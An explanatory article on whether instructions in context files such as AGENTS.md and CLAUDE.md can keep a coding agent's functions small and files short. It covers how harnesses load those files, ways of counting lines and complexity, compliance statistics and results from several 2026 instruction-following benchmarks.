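# Can prompts keep a coding agent's functions small and files short?

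## What a size rule is and how it reaches a coding agent

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex CLI, is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it read files, edit them and run commands. Along with a task, people often give the agent standing instructions, such as how to test the code or how the code should look. A size rule is any standing instruction to keep functions small or files short, with or without a number. A size limit is a size rule that includes a number and a way of counting, such as at most 40 source lines per function.

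Suppose a developer writes "keep functions small and files short" in a project's instructions, then asks the agent for a feature that imports customer records from spreadsheets. The agent returns a working program that passes the tests, but the whole import is in one 200-line function, even though the rule was in the model's input throughout. How much does such an instruction control the code the agent writes, and what would the developer have to add to control it more?

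### From the file to the prompt

A language model takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles its prompt and runs its tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex CLI. The harness sends the prompt to the model, which produces either a final reply to the user or a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If it produces a tool call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final reply. A single user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

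The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the harness has to rebuild and resend everything relevant each time (Valente, 2026, *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents*). A new session, meaning one continuous run of an agent on a task, also starts without the conversation from the last one. An instruction that should apply every time therefore has to be stored outside the model, usually in a context file, which is a text file of project instructions that the harness loads into the prompt. Codex CLI reads AGENTS.md. Claude Code long read only CLAUDE.md, so projects with an AGENTS.md had to import or link it, but it has also read AGENTS.md since 18 September 2026, according to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026).

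Claude Code and Codex CLI load instruction files when they start. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude Code joins the files from the working directory and every directory above it, placing the developer's personal file before the project's. It adds files from subdirectories later, when the agent reads something there. According to OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*, Codex CLI begins with a personal file and then goes from the project's root down to the current directory, taking at most one file from each directory. It does this once per run, so a rule added to AGENTS.md during a session isn't loaded until the next run. It also stops adding files once their combined size reaches a cap, which is 32 KiB by default. A size rule can therefore fail because it was never loaded. Developers can check this in Claude Code with the command `/context`, which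 lists the loaded files, and in Codex CLI by asking for a summary of the current instructions.

The harness adds its own words to the context file before the model receives it. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, give the text that Claude Code and Codex CLI add. Claude Code puts the file in a user message, the same kind of message that carries the developer's request, directly after the system prompt, which holds the maker's own instructions. It adds an introduction stating that the file's instructions will "OVERRIDE any default behavior" and that the model "MUST follow them exactly as written". Codex CLI also uses a user message, but without capitalized commands. It puts the heading "AGENTS.md instructions for" and the project's path above the file's contents, which it encloses in a pair of INSTRUCTIONS tags.

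The makers' own material supports this. Anthropic places CLAUDE.md in a user message after the system prompt, and Bolin says Codex's user instructions have the role "user". A change to the Codex source, *Update user instruction message format (#6010)*, includes a test with the same heading and tags.

| | Claude Code | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of message | User message, directly after the system prompt | User message, after messages about the sandbox and any developer instructions |
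| Words around the file | An introduction that demands exact compliance | A heading with the project's path, and INSTRUCTIONS tags |
| When it loads | At session start; subdirectory files when the agent reads files there | Once per run |
| Maximum size | 4 MiB per file; skips anything larger | 32 KiB for all files together, unless the user raises it |
| Existing code | Tool output, when the agent opens a file | Tool output, when the agent opens a file |

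Bolin lists four message roles for Codex, from highest to lowest priority: system, developer, user and assistant. A size rule in AGENTS.md ranks below system and developer messages and has the same priority as the user's typed request, which comes later in the prompt.

The project's existing code is not part of this opening material. It enters the prompt as tool output when the agent opens a file. Xu and Wu point out that developers train models to prioritize system and user messages over tool output to protect against prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or file to redirect the agent. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, gives tool output no authority of its own. In principle, then, one sentence asking for small functions takes priority over a repository full of long ones. In an experiment with outdated context files, agents mostly followed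 the file when it conflicted with the code.

That experiment set one definite convention against another, such as `print` against logging. "Small" is less definite. Models do act on tool output when no instruction covers the matter, and a rule that never says how small leaves the acceptable length largely open. An agent that has just read six 150-line functions may well treat that length as normal, and this would not break the rule.

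### Why the rule influences the code without settling it

A model writes its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on all the text before it. Putting a size rule in the prompt makes some continuations more likely, such as ending a function early or moving a step into a helper. The harness resends the history with every call, so the model's input always includes the rule, along with the feature request, the code the agent has read and the latest test results. Habits the model learned in training also affect what it writes. The rule is therefore one influence among several, and no choice depends on it alone.

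Nothing checks the result either. Valente built a small coding agent called Ark to show the parts of such systems, and its central loop is 18 lines of Python. On each pass, Ark prompts the model for its next tool request. If the request is to read a file, search for text or run the tests, Ark runs the tool and records the output for the next prompt. If the request is `finish`, Ark passes the model's patch, a list of lines to add and remove, to a handler that makes some final checks. The run then ends, unless the handler returns nothing, in which case the loop continues. A maximum number of passes prevents the run from continuing forever.

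That loop doesn't measure the length of functions or files. A length check added to the handler could make the loop send the model back to work. Without one, the program ends when the model signals that it is finished. Codex CLI is a far larger system, but Bolin describes its loop as ending in the same way, when the model stops calling tools.

Ark's system prompt also allows for context files. Its last line tells the model to follow any workspace instructions in the user prompt "as local guidance". Valente added another line forbidding the model to edit a file it has not read, after seeing it produce patches for files it had never opened. This rule is also just an instruction in the prompt, though a few lines of code could have checked it by comparing the patch with the record of files read.

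Length is also hard to control by instruction because a function's final length isn't known until the last edit, whereas a line's indentation is visible as soon as the model writes it. Agents build up code in patches, and five patches of 40 lines each can make a 200-line function without any one of them looking excessive. Ordinary tests don't catch this, because they check only what a function does. An agent with shell access can run a command that counts lines, but only if the model happens to generate that command.

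Anthropic's documentation describes CLAUDE.md as context, not enforced configuration, and warns that there is "no guarantee of strict compliance", especially with vague or conflicting instructions. Claude Code's introduction to the file, which uses capitals, is also only text in the prompt. It may make compliance more likely, but it can't guarantee it.

Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, a reference work checked against Anthropic's documentation in November 2026, separates four layers of control: instructions, permission rules, sandboxing and isolation by the operating system. Instructions are advisory, and the other three are enforced. Soldani calls the belief that an instruction in a project file constrains an agent the most persistent category error in current practice. This matters more for a size rule than for many other rules. A developer can replace an instruction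 to stay out of a folder with a permission rule, but permissions and sandboxes govern which actions an agent may take, and writing a long function is the same action as writing a short one. To make a size rule firmer, the developer has to add a check on the code itself, which is why OpenAI's *Customization* advises backing AGENTS.md with linters, programs that check source code against fixed rules without running it.

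### Why people write size rules, and how many do

Programmers wanted small functions long before coding agents existed. A reader can take in a short function whole, and a reviewer can see what a change to it affects. A function that does one job is easier to test on its own and to reuse. Short files help people find things and keep unrelated changes apart. Agents add another reason to keep files short. Whatever an agent reads goes into its prompt, which has a maximum length, so opening a long file to read one function can take up room that the task needs.

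Valente used Codex to write almost all of the code for Ark and reviewed everything it produced. Of the project's 150 commits, 55 were for refactoring, which means restructuring code without changing what it does, to make it more modular and readable. Only 13% were for features. Ark was a single exploratory project whose author wanted unusually clear code for teaching, so the proportion will not carry over to ordinary work, but restructuring code that already ran took a large share of the effort there.

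Guidance on code style is common in context files. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) collected 2,303 of these files from 1,925 repositories where coding agents had contributed (922 for Claude Code, 694 for Codex and 687 for GitHub Copilot). Two inspectors sorted the contents of a random sample of 332 files into 16 categories, agreeing on about 80% of the labels, and a third inspector resolved the rest. Implementation details, which include code style, appeared in 70.8% of the files, compared with 75.9% for testing, 68.1% for architecture and 44.6% for maintenance, which includes readability. Security and performance each appeared in less than 15%.

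A size rule could fall under implementation details or maintenance, and none of the 16 categories covers size rules alone. A file that contains one also contains many other instructions. The median file was 485 words long for Claude Code, 535 for Copilot and about 336 for Codex, and the files tend to grow because the typical edit adds far more words than it removes.

Zarzycki's October 2026 census covered more prominent projects, 22,854 active GitHub repositories with at least 1,000 stars. Of these, 26.3% had an AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md at the root, as did 59.6% of the 89 most-starred. Among the projects with such files, 74.4% had rules on code conventions and quality. That is close to the earlier figure for implementation details, although the two studies defined their categories differently. The specific subject closest to size that Zarzycki singles out is code design, which is among the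 most common but appears in under half of the projects. The subject figures are rough because language models assigned the subjects, and when Zarzycki labelled 60 statements by hand, the models' labels matched on the broad subject area only 43 to 50% of the time.

These figures show that instructions related to size rules are common, but not how common size rules themselves are. One example is in the AGENTS.md of csm-sentinel, a Python project, which Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues reproduce in part. The file specifies 4-space indentation and a naming style for each kind of object, then includes the instruction "Prefer type hints and small, focused functions." A reviewer can check the indentation and the names, but can't tell whether a 60-line function breaks the rule, because the rule doesn't define "small".

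## Choosing a limit that can be checked

The instruction in csm-sentinel to prefer "small, focused functions" gives no length, so there is no way to calculate a compliance rate, the share of functions that satisfy a rule. Calculating one requires classifying every function as compliant or not, and a second person or a program should get the same result.

Human reviewers seem to have a length in mind. *What reviewers call a Long Method is a length* (Sagenschneider, 2026) analyzed 3,054 reviews in which 26 professional developers decided whether methods (functions that belong to a class) from open-source Java projects were "Long Methods", a common label for functions that have grown too long. Among methods that call others in the same project, reviewers applied the label in 1.0% of reviews when the method had up to 10 lines, 24.3% at 11 to 25 lines, 81.6% at 26 to 50 and 94.0% at 51 to 100.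 Methods that make no such calls followed much the same pattern.

Sagenschneider then tested nine cutoffs between 10 and 100 lines to find the one that best matched the reviewers' majority verdicts. On half of the data, "26 lines or more" did best. In the other half, reviewers called 125 of the 1,033 methods long. The cutoff flagged 131, including 103 of those 125. Its Matthews correlation coefficient was 0.777, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Cutoffs of 20 and 30 lines did about as well, but the coefficient fell to 0.644 at 40 lines. Sagenschneider also tried 34 measures based on a method's variables and data flow, and all of them did worse than length.

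The best-fitting cutoff still varied by reviewer, from 17 to 34 lines among the ten who had each called at least ten methods long. A 25-line function would therefore be too long for some and fine for others, and telling an agent only to write "small" functions doesn't specify which standard to apply.

The 26-line figure needs some caution. Sagenschneider, the study's only author, set out to test a different idea, about how data passes between methods, and that idea failed. The length result came afterwards, and Sagenschneider chose the nine candidates after reading reviews from both halves of the data, which makes the second half a weaker check. All the code is Java, and about half of the data in the second half comes from ten project owners. Sagenschneider also maintains a software framework that the original idea would have supported, though the result went against that interest. The figure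 describes what people find long to read, not the length at which an agent starts to have trouble with a function.

### What counts as a line

Sagenschneider counted the lines of code in a method's own body. Other ways of counting can give a different number for the same function, so a limit needs a unit as well as a number. Physical lines are all the lines in the function, including blank lines and comments, which source lines of code (SLOC) exclude. Statements are individual instructions, however many lines each one takes.

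Suppose the limit is 15 lines per function, and the agent's spreadsheet importer contains this Python function:

```python
def import_row(row, seen):
    """Turn one spreadsheet row into a customer record.

    Returns None if the row is empty or a duplicate.
    """
    # Spreadsheets often end with blank rows.
    if not row:
        return None

    # Two rows with the same address are one customer.
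    email = row["email"].strip().lower()
    if email in seen:
        return None
    seen.add(email)

    return Customer(
        name=row["name"],
        email=email,
        phone=row["phone"],
        country=row["country"],
    )
```

The function has 21 physical lines, 13 source lines and, excluding the `def` line and the docstring (the description in triple quotes), 7 statements. It breaks a limit of 15 physical lines but meets a limit of 15 source lines. However, a docstring is technically a string and not a comment, so a simple counter may include its three non-blank lines, which brings the function to 16 source lines and over the limit. *Breakpoint* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents, excludes both comments and docstrings from its definition of lines of code.

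All these units have drawbacks. A limit on physical lines counts comments and blank lines, so an agent can comply by deleting them. The number of source lines depends on layout. Putting the final `Customer(...)` call on one line cuts the function above from 13 source lines to 8. The number of statements doesn't depend on layout, but a long function can have very few. The documentation for *max-lines-per-function*, a rule in the JavaScript linter ESLint, includes a 16-line function that builds a web page table from nested calls and is a single statement.

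Source lines are probably the best compromise for a size rule. They leave the agent free to write comments, and they are close to what Sagenschneider measured. A formatter, a program that rewrites code in a standard layout, mostly stops the line count from depending on where the agent puts its line breaks.

### Which code the limit covers

Functions can contain other functions. In the web page example, ESLint counts the inner functions' lines toward the outer function's 16. If it counted them only separately, an agent could bring a 200-line function under the limit by dividing it into inner functions, without making it any shorter to scroll through. Tools also differ on where a function starts. ESLint includes the line with the function's name and parameters, but Biome's *noExcessiveLinesPerFunction*, which its developers modeled on the ESLint rule, counts only the body. The two counts differ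 by ten lines or more for a function that lists ten parameters on separate lines.

Tests and generated files often deserve an exemption. A test can be long because it lists many inputs and expected results, and splitting it may only make it harder to read. If a generated file is split, the program that produces it will undo the split the next time it runs. Ruff, a Python linter, skips folders such as `dist` and `node_modules` by default, since these usually hold build output and downloaded packages. A project with generated files elsewhere has to name those folders itself. Naming them in the rule also helps, because "except generated code" would leave the agent to decide what qualifies.

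Existing code is a harder case. Suppose a project already has a 200-line function and the agent adds five lines to it. If the limit covers all code, the agent fails because of a function that was too long before it started. If the limit covers only new functions, the agent passes and can keep extending old ones. complexipy, a tool that limits the complexity of Python functions, avoids both problems by recording the functions already over the limit in a snapshot file. The check fails if a new function crosses the limit or a recorded one gets worse, and functions are removed from the record once they meet the limit. The same scheme would work for length, so the 200-line function could shrink or stay the same but not grow.

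### Picking the number

Linters' default limits are a convenient place to start. ESLint has one rule for function length and another, *max-lines*, for file length. Both count blank lines and comments unless the project changes the settings. For Python, Pylint's *too-many-statements / R0915* limits statements in a function, and its *too-many-lines / C0302* limits lines in a file. Pylint's *Standard Checkers* lists the default values. Ruff adopted the statement limit, as Astral's *too-many-statements (PLR0915)* explains, but Astral lists no Ruff counterpart to the file limit.

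| Linter | Default limit per function | Default limit per file |
|---|---|---|
| ESLint | 50 physical lines | 300 physical lines |
| Pylint | 50 statements | 1,000 lines |
| Ruff | 50 statements | No equivalent of Pylint's rule |

The three limits of 50 in the table don't all measure the same thing. `import_row` would use 21 of the 50 lines that ESLint allows and about 7 of the 50 statements that Pylint allows. Pylint's standard checks don't include a limit on lines per function, so a Python developer who wants one would have to use another tool or a short script.

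ESLint's documentation says that recommended limits on file length usually range from 100 to 500 lines, and that most people would agree a file shouldn't have thousands. *Max Module Length*, a rule for the language Erlang, has a default limit of 500 lines but doesn't count comments or blank lines, so it allows longer files than a 500-line limit in ESLint would.

Existing code can also guide the choice of limit. *Clean Code In Practice* (2025) measured code from Apache, Google and Microsoft in five programming languages. Most functions had at most 40 lines, and about three quarters of files had at most 600. Setting limits near those values means asking the agent for roughly what experienced teams already write.

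The reviewers in Sagenschneider's data were stricter than the linters. A function that just meets ESLint's default might have 50 physical lines, 10 of them blank or comments. Reviewers applied the "Long Method" label about four times out of five to functions in the range of the remaining 40 lines of code. A limit of 25 source lines would come closer to their judgment, but most reviewers had not called 28 of the 131 methods flagged by the 26-line cutoff long. Under a hard limit, the agent would have to split those too. A limit of 25 to 30 source lines suits a team that wants nearly every function to look short to a reviewer, while 40 suits a team that mainly wants to prevent clearly long functions.

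With these choices made, "keep functions small and files short" could become:

> Every function you add or change must have at most 40 source lines. Count the signature and any nested functions, but not blank lines, comments or docstrings. Files must have at most 400 source lines, counted the same way. Ignore `tests/` and `src/generated/`. If a function or file was already over its limit, don't make it longer.

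A program can check all of this by comparing the code before and after the agent's work. Many other instructions, such as the "focused" in csm-sentinel's rule, can't be turned into something a program can check.

### Why length and complexity differ

People often want short functions so that the code is easy to follow, but a short function can still have complicated logic. This complexity is usually measured by cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. Astral's *complex-structure (C901)* gives the simplest way to calculate it, which is to count the decision points (places where the program can go two or more ways) and add one.

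`import_row` has two decision points, both `if` statements, so its complexity is 3. The three paths are an empty row, a duplicate customer and a new customer. The formal definition, which *Breakpoint* also gives, uses a graph of the function:

$$M = E - N + 2P$$

N is the number of nodes, which are stretches of code without a branch. E is the number of edges, the possible jumps between nodes, and P is the number of separate graphs, which is 1 for a single function. The six nodes in `import_row` are the two tests (each with any code leading up to it), the three endings, and the exit where the endings meet. There are seven edges, two from each test and one from each ending to the exit. The result is 7 − 6 + 2 = 3, the same as before.

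Long code can be less complex than short code. The 16 lines in ESLint's web page example contain no decisions, so their complexity is 1. ESLint's *complexity* rule gives the single line `x = a || b || c` a complexity of 3, because the program may stop at `a`, go on to `b` or go on to `c`. According to Pylint's documentation, a limit on complexity prevents people from getting around a line limit with one very complex line.

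Researchers disagree about how much the difference between line count and complexity matters in practice. *Defect patterns and software metric correlations in a mature ubiquitous system* found the two measures "almost interchangeable" in one widely used library, which had about four executable lines for every unit of complexity.

But the 2019 analysis covered only that library and forced its fitted line through zero, which tends to make a fit look stronger. *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC* (Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2016) covered 17.6 million Java methods and 6.3 million C functions and found only a moderate linear correlation between length and complexity. It concluded that measuring complexity adds information even when length is known. The size of its sample makes it the better guide to code in general. Longer functions tend to have more branches,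 but the length of a particular function is a poor predictor of its complexity.

A team that cares about tangled logic should therefore set a second limit, on complexity. Pylint and Ruff both use a default maximum of 10, although Pylint calculates complexity only if the project loads an extension. Structural erosion, a measure of how much of a program's complexity sits in its most complex functions, uses the same threshold. ESLint's default is 20. The team should also state how it counts complexity, because ESLint offers two methods. The classic method adds one for each case in a `switch` statement, which chooses among several options, while the modified method adds one for the whole statement. One function in ESLint's documentation scores 5 under the classic method and 3 under the modified one.

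### What "reliably" could mean

Suppose an agent writes 40 functions in a session and 38 of them meet the limit. Its per-function compliance rate is 95%, but the session still contains two violations. A developer who wants to merge the work without looking for long functions cares more about the share of sessions with no violations.

If each function independently complies with probability p, the probability that all n functions comply is pⁿ. For 40 functions at 95%, that is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so roughly seven in eight sessions of that size would contain at least one violation.

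| Per-function rate | All of 10 comply | All of 40 comply | All of 100 comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 1.5% | Under 0.01% |
| 95% | 60% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 96% | 90% |

For 95% of 40-function sessions to have no violations, the agent would have to keep about 99.87% of functions within the limit, which allows roughly one violation in 780 functions.

Functions in a session are not independent. The same model writes them for the same task with the same code in its prompt, so violations are likely to cluster. Suppose every function is too long in 5% of sessions and every function complies in the rest. The per-function rate is still 95%, but 95% of sessions are free of violations. The per-function rate could be the same if every session had exactly two violations. Because that rate can't distinguish these cases, anyone testing an agent should also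 count the sessions without violations.

Neither rate shows how far a function exceeds the limit. With a limit of 40 lines, a function of 42 lines and one of 400 count the same. Short helper functions can also hide a long one. For example, a session with one 400-line function and 39 tiny helpers has a per-function rate of 97.5%. Reporting the length of the longest function in each session makes such cases visible.

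A small test can also make an agent look more reliable than it is. Even if a developer finds no violations in 20 sessions, the true violation rate could be well above zero. If the true rate per session is q, the probability of seeing no violations in n independent sessions is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for q gives the upper 95% confidence bound, which is approximately 3/n (the "rule of three"). For 20 sessions, the bound is about 15%, so the result is compatible with a violation in about one session in seven. Getting the bound down to 1% takes about 300 sessions without a violation.

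The n in this rule must be the number of independent trials. Ten sessions of 40 functions contain 400 functions, which would give an upper bound of 3/400, or less than 1%, on the violation rate per function. But if violations cluster by session, the developer has only ten independent trials, and the upper bound on the share of sessions with a violation is about 30%.

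## How often agents follow stated rules in controlled tests

Few teams will run 300 sessions to test one rule, so published benchmarks are the most practical guide to how much compliance to expect. No benchmark seems to score a limit on function length or file length alone. Three from 2026 come close because they test many rules at once, including some about numbers, code style or branching.

Huang, Que and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-IF*, gave 12 models 60 coding tasks, each with several user messages, and ran every task three times per model, for 2,160 runs. They took their first rules from a survey of CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md and similar files in public GitHub projects, then added more with a language model's help. Each task came with 25 to 35 rules, spread over the places where an agent receives instructions, such as the system prompt, a context file and the user's request. They could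 score only 10 to 27 rules per task, because the agent had no occasion to follow or break the rest. Across all tasks, they scored 256 different rules.

### Separating compliance from coincidence

Each rule gets a verdict of pass, fail or not applicable in each run. A program decides 13.3% of the verdicts by searching for a text pattern, parsing the code, comparing files or running a command. The rest involve a judge, another language model (GPT-5.2) that compares the record of the run with written criteria. The judge votes three times and the majority counts. After excluding verdicts where the rule didn't apply and a few partial passes, 37,616 remain. Accuracy is the share of these that are passes, and it ranged from 72.1% for StepFun 3.5 to 85.9% for Claude Opus 4.7.

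A pass doesn't show that the rule had any effect. If a model always indents Python code with four spaces, a rule that requires four spaces will pass every time, and deleting the rule would change nothing. To find such cases, Huang and colleagues had nine models do the tasks with the rule withheld. When at least five of the nine behaved the same way, that behavior set the rule's label. A rule that asks for something models would not usually do unprompted is an against-prior rule, and against-prior accuracy counts only those rules:

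$$\text{AP-Acc}(a) = \frac{\sum_{(i,r)\in E_a,\ r\in P} z_{a,i,r}}{|\{(i,r)\in E_a : r\in P\}|}$$

Here *a* is the model and E is the set of its pass-or-fail verdicts, each for a rule *r* in a task *i*. P is the set of against-prior rules, and *z* is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Suppose a model gets 20 verdicts and 16 are passes, so its accuracy is 80%. If 10 of the 20 verdicts are on against-prior rules and 7 of those are passes, its against-prior accuracy is 70%.

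Every model scored lower on the against-prior rules than it did overall, with against-prior scores from 66.1% to 78.6%. The average gap was 5.8 percentage points. This understates the difference between against-prior rules and the rest, because against-prior rules supply about half of the verdicts in the overall score. The pass rate was about 72% for against-prior rules and 84% for all others.

The labels are not equally reliable. Only 44% of the against-prior verdicts have a label that matches the result of withholding the rule. Another 46.5% rely on earlier manual labels, and the origin of the rest is unknown. When Huang and colleagues used only the labels from the withholding test, the gap grew to 11.8 points, so the weaker labels probably don't explain the gap.

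A size limit doesn't fit clearly into either group, because most functions are short anyway. Suppose an agent keeps 90% of its functions to 40 lines or fewer without a limit, and 95% with a 40-line limit. The rule has prevented only half of the violations, even though 95% of functions comply. The limit may change nothing on a task that calls for simple functions. The against-prior score is a better guide for a task that invites a long import routine, because there the limit works against what the model would otherwise write.

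### Rules about numbers and maximums

Huang and colleagues group rules by subject and by logical form, such as requiring something, forbidding it or setting a bound. An instruction to write at least two tests, for example, could have workflow as its subject and a minimum as its form. Both groupings include a "quantitative" category. Rules in the quantitative-limits family had the highest pass rate of any subject, 82.6%, with individual models between 74.9% and 92.4%. Rules that set a numeric maximum or minimum passed 79.4% of the time, whatever their subject.

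A limit on function length could belong to several of these groups:

| Group of rules in Harness-IF | Grouped by | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative limits | Subject | 82.6% |
| Code style | Subject | 79.2% |
| Numeric maximums and minimums | Logical form | 79.4% |
| Prohibitions and maximums | Logical form | 79.2% |

The last row comes from an analysis of failures. Agents broke 20.8% of the rules that forbid something or set a maximum and 23.8% of the rules that require something or set a minimum. They were about as likely to go over a limit as to leave out something required.

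None of the four groups isolates code size. In the closest example, two agents far exceeded a stated cap on output size. Huang and colleagues don't specify the kind of output or how often agents broke the cap.

The percentages also depend heavily on the judge, which was involved in 86.8% of the verdicts. When Huang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rejudge a sample of 200 verdicts, both judges gave a clear result in 116 cases and agreed on only 62.1% of those. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.163. Some models' pass rates changed by 30 to 40 points. In an earlier comparison that used a slightly different voting scheme, agreement with human verdicts was 69%.

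Accuracy also varied when the same model repeated the same task. The best and worst of the three rounds differed by 15.6 points on average, more than the 13.7-point gap between the top and bottom models. Huang and colleagues chose the 60 tasks from 80 candidates partly because they separated the models well, so the tasks may not match the difficulty of everyday work.

The verdicts that involved no judge are especially relevant because a program would normally check a line limit. Among those 5,013 verdicts, the average gap between accuracy and against-prior accuracy was larger than in the full set, at 13.1 points. The pass rate was about 85% overall, which puts against-prior rules at about 72%, the same as in the full set, so the gap is wider because the models did better on the other rules. Only 977 of these verdicts concern against-prior rules, and few of those are likely to involve size.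 Still, the matching 72% rate makes it less likely that the low against-prior score comes from an unreliable judge.

### When two instructions conflict

A size rule in a context file may conflict with an instruction elsewhere, such as a request to put everything in one script. Huang and colleagues tested this kind of conflict separately, with nine older models and four pairs of opposing style rules. They put the two rules of a pair in different places, gave the agent a fixed task, and used a program to check which rule it had followed. They then swapped the rules so that they wouldn't mistake a preference for one rule for a preference for one place.

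Of the 916 runs, 889 had a clear winner. When the places were ranked by how often they won, with 1 as the best rank, the system prompt, the context file and the user's request each had an average rank of 2.22. Tool descriptions came next at 3.78, and descriptions of skills, which are reusable sets of instructions that an agent can load for particular jobs, came last at 4.56.

The tie is a little surprising because the user's request comes last in the prompt, so it should have won if later text simply overrode earlier text. The pooled results also didn't match Bolin's ranking of message roles for Codex, which would favor the system prompt. This evidence is limited, since only six of the nine models showed the full ordering when analyzed alone, and the test covered only four pairs of style rules. A developer can reasonably conclude that a context file is a strong place for a size rule, but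 not that an agent will follow the rule over a request that contradicts it.

### What happens over a longer session

*MTAC-IFBench* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in conditions closer to a working session. Each of its 100 projects begins with a basic skeleton and grows over 5 to 10 user messages, or turns, that add or change features. A context file gives the agent up to eight rules for the whole session, and each turn can add or replace up to two. On average, about 13 rules apply at any time. The main experiment ran 11 models in Claude Code.

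This benchmark's "quantity" category covers ranges and exact values for things like lines of code, as well as caps on loop nesting and cyclomatic complexity. One sample rule is "Each file you generate must contain between 200 and 500 lines." This is the closest rule to a limit on file length in any of the three benchmarks, but Wen and colleagues don't score it separately from other quantity rules.

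The paper calls agents' success on the quantity category "remarkably low." It lists controlling quantities precisely as one of their main weaknesses, along with coordinating steps and keeping names and programming style consistent across a project. Agents had almost no trouble with rules about file encoding or where to put files.

In Harness-IF, by contrast, quantitative limits were the easiest family of rules to follow. Differences in the kinds of limit tested may explain much of the gap. A sample exact-value rule in MTAC-IFBench requires exactly four comment lines in every code file, so an agent can fail by writing too many or too few. The file-length rule also has a minimum, so a 30-line settings file breaks it. An ordinary size limit has only a maximum, so any short function satisfies it. Wen and colleagues also told the model that wrote the rules to choose ones an agent would probably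 break if they were left unstated. Their result is therefore more a warning about exact counts than an estimate of how often agents follow a simple maximum.

Compliance fell as sessions went on. Four of the 11 models show the range:

| Model | Rules followed, turns 1–2 | Rules followed, turns 9–10 | Turns with no violation, 1–2 | Turns with no violation, 9–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 85.8% | 76.1% | 27.6% | 2.6% |
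| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.4% | 76.2% | 19.0% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.6% | 58.2% | 28.1% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.4% | 49.7% | 4.5% | 0% |

Across all turns, the models followed 60.6% to 80.4% of the rules. The best model, GLM-5.2, followed every rule in only 12.7% of turns.

Perfect turns become rarer partly because the rules accumulate. If an agent followed each rule 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would follow all of 8 rules 17% of the time but all of 20 only 1% of the time. Accumulation can't explain why the share of individual rules followed also fell. One likely cause is that the project keeps growing. A rule about every file is harder to satisfy with 30 files than with 3, and a file that breaks it in turn 2 can keep failing the check until the agent repairs it. The same is true of a size limit, since one long function is enough to break it. The last turns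 also come only from the longer projects, which may be harder in other ways.

Over successive turns, compliance held up better for rules in the context file than for rules in user messages. Agents had more trouble with user messages that replaced an earlier rule than with those that added a new one. For example, raising a function limit from 40 to 60 lines halfway through a session replaces a rule but leaves the old limit in the conversation. Wen and colleagues also moved the context file's rules to the system prompt or the first user message in 30 projects, and compliance was usually best when the rules stayed in the file.

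Compliance depended on the harness as well as the model. Switching GLM-5.2 from Claude Code to OpenCode lowered the share of rules it followed from 80.4% to 76.8%, and its share of perfect turns from 12.7% to 6.7%.

These verdicts seem more reliable than those in Harness-IF. Scripts check the objective rules, and an agent inspects the project to judge the others. On a sample of 400 rule checks, verdicts from both methods matched those of human reviewers about 92% of the time.

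### Rules that a linter can check

The verdicts are most consistent in the third benchmark, *SWE-IF*, which uses no judge. Zhong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started with the more than 800 rules in the Python linter Ruff, added some about documentation, and narrowed the collection to 30. Ruff checks 27 of them, and short programs check the other three by inspecting the code or text.

One study tested 31 language models, including Claude 4 Opus and GPT 5, on short Python problems with up to five rules each. The models had no tools and no existing project to work in, so the results apply to models writing short pieces of code, not to full coding agents. Most of these models are at least a year old.

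Zhong and colleagues print five of their rules in full. One limits the number of branches in a function, counting `if`, `elif` and `else` statements, `for` loops, `try-except` clauses and `match-case` statements. The default maximum is 2, and they recommend 2 to 4 for short problems. The `import_row` function has only two branches, both `if` statements, so it would just pass the default. This is a demanding limit, far below the complexity of 10 that Ruff allows by default. Another of the five rules caps line length at 79 characters by default, but it doesn't limit the length of a function.

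The branch limit has no published score of its own. It belongs to a category of nine rules called "Logic & Code Patterns". When models received five rules in a single prompt, their compliance in that category varied widely:

| Model | Everyday programming tasks | Programming contest problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 93.6% | 84.7% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 88.7% | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.4% | 76.5% |
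| Kimi K2 | 70.9% | 49.6% |

All seven models in this breakdown did worse on the contest problems. Contest solutions often need many branches, so a limit of about two would conflict more with the obvious way to write them. Length limits probably have a similar effect, since they matter most when the straightforward solution is long. However, branching may not explain the whole gap, because the mix of rules also differed between the two sets of problems and the category contains eight rules besides the branch limit. The tested rules were also skewed toward harder ones, because Zhong and colleagues removed most of those that Gemini 2.5 Flash already followed more than 90% of the time.

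Adding rules only slightly reduced compliance with each one. On the everyday tasks, Claude 4 Opus followed 88.8% of rules when given one and 85.6% when given five. It followed all five in only 46.8% of tasks, close to the 46% expected if failures were independent (0.856⁵). So a size limit may lose little of its effect when it shares a short prompt with four other rules, though the code is much less likely to satisfy all of them. This may not hold for context files, many of which contain far more than five rules.

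Zhong and colleagues also had models solve each problem without extra rules first, then gave them the rules one at a time and had them revise the code after each. GPT 5 satisfied all five rules in 48.5% of everyday tasks this way, up from 34.4% with a single prompt. Averaged over all models, the improvement was 3 to 4.5 points on everyday tasks and about 8 on contest problems, though some models did worse. For a size limit, this suggests asking for working code first and then telling the agent to split anything too long.

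The revisions broke more code than putting all the rules in one prompt, though. Compared with the same everyday tasks without rules, the share solved correctly fell by an average of 5.8% with five rules in one prompt and 9.3% with five rounds of revision. Tests are therefore worth rerunning after an agent shortens working functions.

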